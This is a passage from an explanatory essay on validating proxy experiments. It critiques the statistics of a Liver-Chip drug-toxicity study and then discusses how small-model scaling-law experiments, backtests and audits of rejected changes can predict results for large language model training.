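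A porous membrane separates the chip's two channels. The main type of human liver cell grows in one, and three supporting types grow in the other. The researchers used 870 chips to test 27 drugs, 22 of which they counted as harmful to the liver. An industry consortium had recommended most of the drugs, including seven pairs that each match a harmful drug with a chemically similar but safer one. The staff who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug or dose each chip had received.

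The researchers tracked three signs of damage over a week: a drop in albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make; leakage of a liver enzyme; and changes in the cells' appearance. They then divided each drug's lowest harmful concentration by its peak concentration in patients' blood. A low ratio means the drug harms the cells at close to a normal dose, so they called a drug toxic if its ratio was below a threshold.

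The main results come from the 18 drugs tested on cells from two donors. The comparison uses published results for spheroids, which are small balls of human liver cells.

| | Harmful drugs identified | Harmless drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Liver-Chip, threshold of 50 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 |
| Liver-Chip, revised calculation | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
| Spheroids, threshold of 50 | 8 of 19 (42%) | 2 of 3 |
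| Spheroids, revised calculation | 9 of 19 (47%) | 3 of 3 |

The first threshold was close to one from earlier spheroid research. The revised calculation accounts for the portion of each drug that binds to proteins and so can't act on cells. This correction is sensible, but it required a new threshold, and Ewart and colleagues chose the one that identified the largest number of harmful drugs without flagging a harmless one. They then reported the chip's accuracy on the same drugs they had used to choose the threshold, so the 87% and 100% figures are probably both somewhat optimistic.

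The 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from 62% to 96%. The 100% is even less certain because it is based on three harmless drugs. A chip that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless drugs would still clear all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

The chip's score depends partly on how two debatable cases are counted. One of the two harmful drugs it missed was the antibiotic levofloxacin, which causes liver damage in fewer than one in a million people. The consortium had included levofloxacin as the safer drug in a pair, and if it counts as harmless, the chip identified 13 of 14 harmful drugs. The other case is the asthma drug zileuton. Ewart and colleagues write that the chip failed to detect its toxicity, but they count it as a success, apparently because a very high concentration halved albumin production in one donor's cells. If zileuton counts as a miss, the share of harmful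 drugs detected falls from 87% back to 80%.

The choice of drugs also affects the comparisons with other tests. *A review of complex in vitro cell culture* compares the chip's 87% with "0% with animal tests". Every harmful drug in the study had passed animal tests before reaching patients, so the 0% results from how the drugs were selected. The sample could not include drugs that animal tests had correctly stopped. Soheili and colleagues report that animal results agree with human liver damage in roughly 50% to 60% of cases.

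The spheroids were at a similar disadvantage, since Ewart and colleagues added eight harmful drugs partly because spheroids had predicted them poorly. Without those eight, spheroids would have identified 8 of the remaining 11, or 73%, at the threshold of 50. The chip identified several of the eight, which is good evidence that it can catch drugs that spheroids miss. But the gap between the chip's 87% and the spheroids' 47% overstates how much better the chip would do on an ordinary set of drugs.

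Ewart and colleagues also misread their own figure when they write that a compound with a toxic signal would have about an 87% probability of harming people. The 87% is the share of harmful drugs that the chip flags, not the share of flagged drugs that are harmful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are harmful and the chip wrongly flags 10% of the others, an error rate that three harmless drugs are too few to rule out. The chip would flag 87 harmful candidates and 90 harmless ones, so only about half of the flagged candidates would be harmful.

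The study is still more informative than most arguments for a new test, because it used drugs with known effects in people and blinded the staff. Its design also suits the practical question of what the chip would add after a drug has passed animal tests.

The FDA is considering the chip for a narrower purpose, which is to compare a candidate drug's risk of liver damage with that of another drug in the same class. In September 2024, it accepted a proposal for this use, the first of three steps toward approving the chip as a development tool (FDA, 2024). *Medical Design & Development's Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool (2026)* reports that Emulate has submitted the full set of evidence for the last step.

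In a March 2026 presentation, *Evolution of Organ-on-a-Chip Technology*, Emulate's chief scientist Lorna Ewart showed that an outside laboratory had also detected the toxicity of clozapine, one of the original drugs. She acknowledged that drug companies still want the chips to be more reproducible, to be more reliable, and to test more compounds at once. Repeating a known result in another laboratory shows that the chip gives consistent results. A harder test would be to record the chip's predictions for new drugs before their human trials begin.

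Liver damage that a drug causes in only a few patients is especially hard to predict. *Microphysiological Models for Mechanistic-Based Prediction of Idiosyncratic DILI*, a 2023 review, concludes that no laboratory system yet predicts it accurately and consistently.

### Hundreds of settings for very small models

Model developers can test rejected candidates at a larger size, as *DataDecide* did, because a poor recipe wastes money but doesn't harm patients. They can also set aside the results of larger models, predict them from smaller ones, and then check the predictions.

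Lourie and colleagues used this method in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) to find out why scaling laws from very small models had seemed so unreliable. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them against models of 67 and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for a final test.

The number of hyperparameter combinations tried at each model size mattered most. With four combinations, no scaling law was visible. Sixteen were still too few to estimate the law reliably, but with 256 it became accurate. Other choices affected precision but not whether a law appeared. Researchers have long argued about which parameters to count, but six ways of counting them all gave reasonable curves. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training, by contrast, cut the squared prediction error at the test size by 98%.

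A larger search helps small models more because more of their settings matter. Lourie and colleagues estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which a change noticeably affects the loss near its lowest point. It fell as models grew, eventually to about one. If a developer tries M random combinations, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as

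gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

The formula holds because the closest of M random points in γ dimensions lies about M^(−1/γ) from the best setting, and near that setting the loss rises with the square of the distance. Quadrupling the number of runs therefore only halves the gap in loss if γ is 4, but cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1.

Poor tuning at the smallest size can also distort the prediction for the largest. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and extends it to 268 million. (This simplified version treats the irreducible loss E as known and subtracts it first.) Each size is about double the one before, and the prediction is

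−1.1 × y₄ − 0.2 × y₈ + 0.7 × y₁₇ + 1.6 × y₃₄

where each y is the logarithm at the size shown. If poor tuning makes the loss at 4 million parameters 1% too high, the line becomes steeper and the predicted loss at 268 million comes out about 1.1% too low. A recipe that is especially hard to tune in small models can therefore seem to improve faster with size than it really does.

The weights grow as the line gets longer. For a prediction at about 34 billion parameters they are −3.2, −0.9, 1.4 and 3.7, so a 1% error at 34 million becomes an error of almost 4%. In practice E is also unknown. When Lourie and colleagues estimated the curves independently from 128 runs at each of the four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely different values for E. Their small-model laws predicted well up to about eight times the largest size they had fitted, but these results don't show whether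 such laws would hold at a thousand times that size.

Lourie and colleagues propose dividing the compute unevenly among model sizes to reduce this error. The smallest models get the most runs, because each run uses little compute and errors at that end have a large effect. Estimates for sizes near the middle can be less precise, as the small weight on the 8-million-parameter models suggests. They derive the best division mathematically but leave testing the full procedure to later work.

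### Pre-norm and post-norm as a backtest

The comparison of pre-norm and post-norm models served as a backtest because researchers had already settled the question with larger models. The original 2017 design was post-norm, with normalisation layers after each main block, which made training delicate. Researchers tried pre-norm in 2018. In a 2019 study, researchers favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. The question was settled only in 2020, when Xiong and colleagues published a theoretical explanation.

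Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They could afford so many because training text grew in proportion to model size, which makes compute proportional to the square of the number of parameters. A single run at 1 billion parameters then costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By this rule, the whole experiment cost about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters:

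| Parameters | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Cost in 1-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 0.63 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4.00 |

Most of the compute therefore went on the largest size, which they used to check the curves they had fitted to the other two.

Before comparing the curves, the researchers looked at how hard each design was to tune. As the models grew, more of the pre-norm runs clustered near the lowest loss. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs stayed at a worse loss. Pre-norm's better scaling over these sizes is more convincing because post-norm had four times as many attempts at the two smaller sizes.

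Lourie and colleagues reached the accepted answer, but they had to use some judgement, because the curves with a separate E for each design eventually favoured post-norm. They gave those curves little weight because estimates of E are noisy. Post-norm's tuning problems might also have made its curve too steep, as in the straight-line example. Both are good reasons to be cautious about those curves, but the researchers knew which design the field had chosen. A stronger backtest would cover many old questions and hide the names of the designs from whoever interprets the curves, as Ewart and colleagues hid the names of the drugs.

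Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model. They think small experiments are unlikely to predict the effect of new data until researchers find a better measure than loss. That seems too pessimistic when a decision needs only a ranking, since the benchmark scores of small models in *DataDecide* were enough to rank most pairs of corpora correctly.

### Auditing proxy runs at larger sizes

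Developers have sometimes checked forecasts from small models against the results of very large ones. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on most of the HumanEval programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

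The loss forecast was accurate, and OpenAI had settled on it early, so nobody could adjust the curve to match the result. But the forecast covered only one recipe, so its accuracy doesn't show whether such forecasts can be used to choose the better of two recipes.

More recent projects have used intermediate sizes to test decisions. For much of the Olmo 3 recipe, the last step was less than fivefold, from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. But the data mixture had to carry over from 30-million-parameter proxies to a model a thousand times larger. In their experiments on repeated text, Wang and Kanamori went further by also training larger models with the options their method had discarded.

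A company can also backtest on large models it has already trained. It would train scaled-down versions of two old recipes and check whether they predict which large model came out better. This takes little compute, since the large runs are finished. But successive large models usually differ in many ways at once, so ranking them correctly is only weak evidence that small runs can predict the effects of the small changes developers normally test. Earlier proxy runs also helped choose the old recipes, so any recipes those runs wrongly rejected are missing from the backtest, as in the drug company's table.

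To fill that gap, developers can deliberately train some rejected changes at an intermediate size. Suppose a team has tried 40 changes in proxy runs, accepted ten and rejected 30. It picks five from each group at random and trains them at one-eighth of the target's size. Four of the accepted changes improve the model, and so does one of the rejected ones (again with invented numbers). Scaled up to the full groups, that suggests the following:

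| | Improves the larger model | Does not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by proxy runs | 8 | 2 |
| Rejected by proxy runs | 6 | 24 |

The proxy runs would have found only eight of the 14 useful changes. A team that tracked only the changes it accepted would see an 80% success rate and would not know it had missed the other six.

If compute is proportional to the square of model size, each of these checks uses a sixty-fourth of the target run's compute. The ten changes and a shared baseline together use about a sixth. That is a lot for one audit, but a team can use what it learns in later projects. Experiments also already account for most of the cost of developing a model, according to research that Lourie and colleagues cite.

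Ten changes give only a rough answer. The proxy runs were right about eight of them, but coin flips would do at least that well 5% of the time. The estimate of six missed improvements could fall to zero if the single success among the rejected changes was luck. The team can add checks from each new project, as long as it doesn't revise the proxy method after every disappointing result and then count the same cases as evidence that the new version works. A change that helps at one-eighth of the target size could also stop helping before the full size, so checks on the largest available models are still the most informative.
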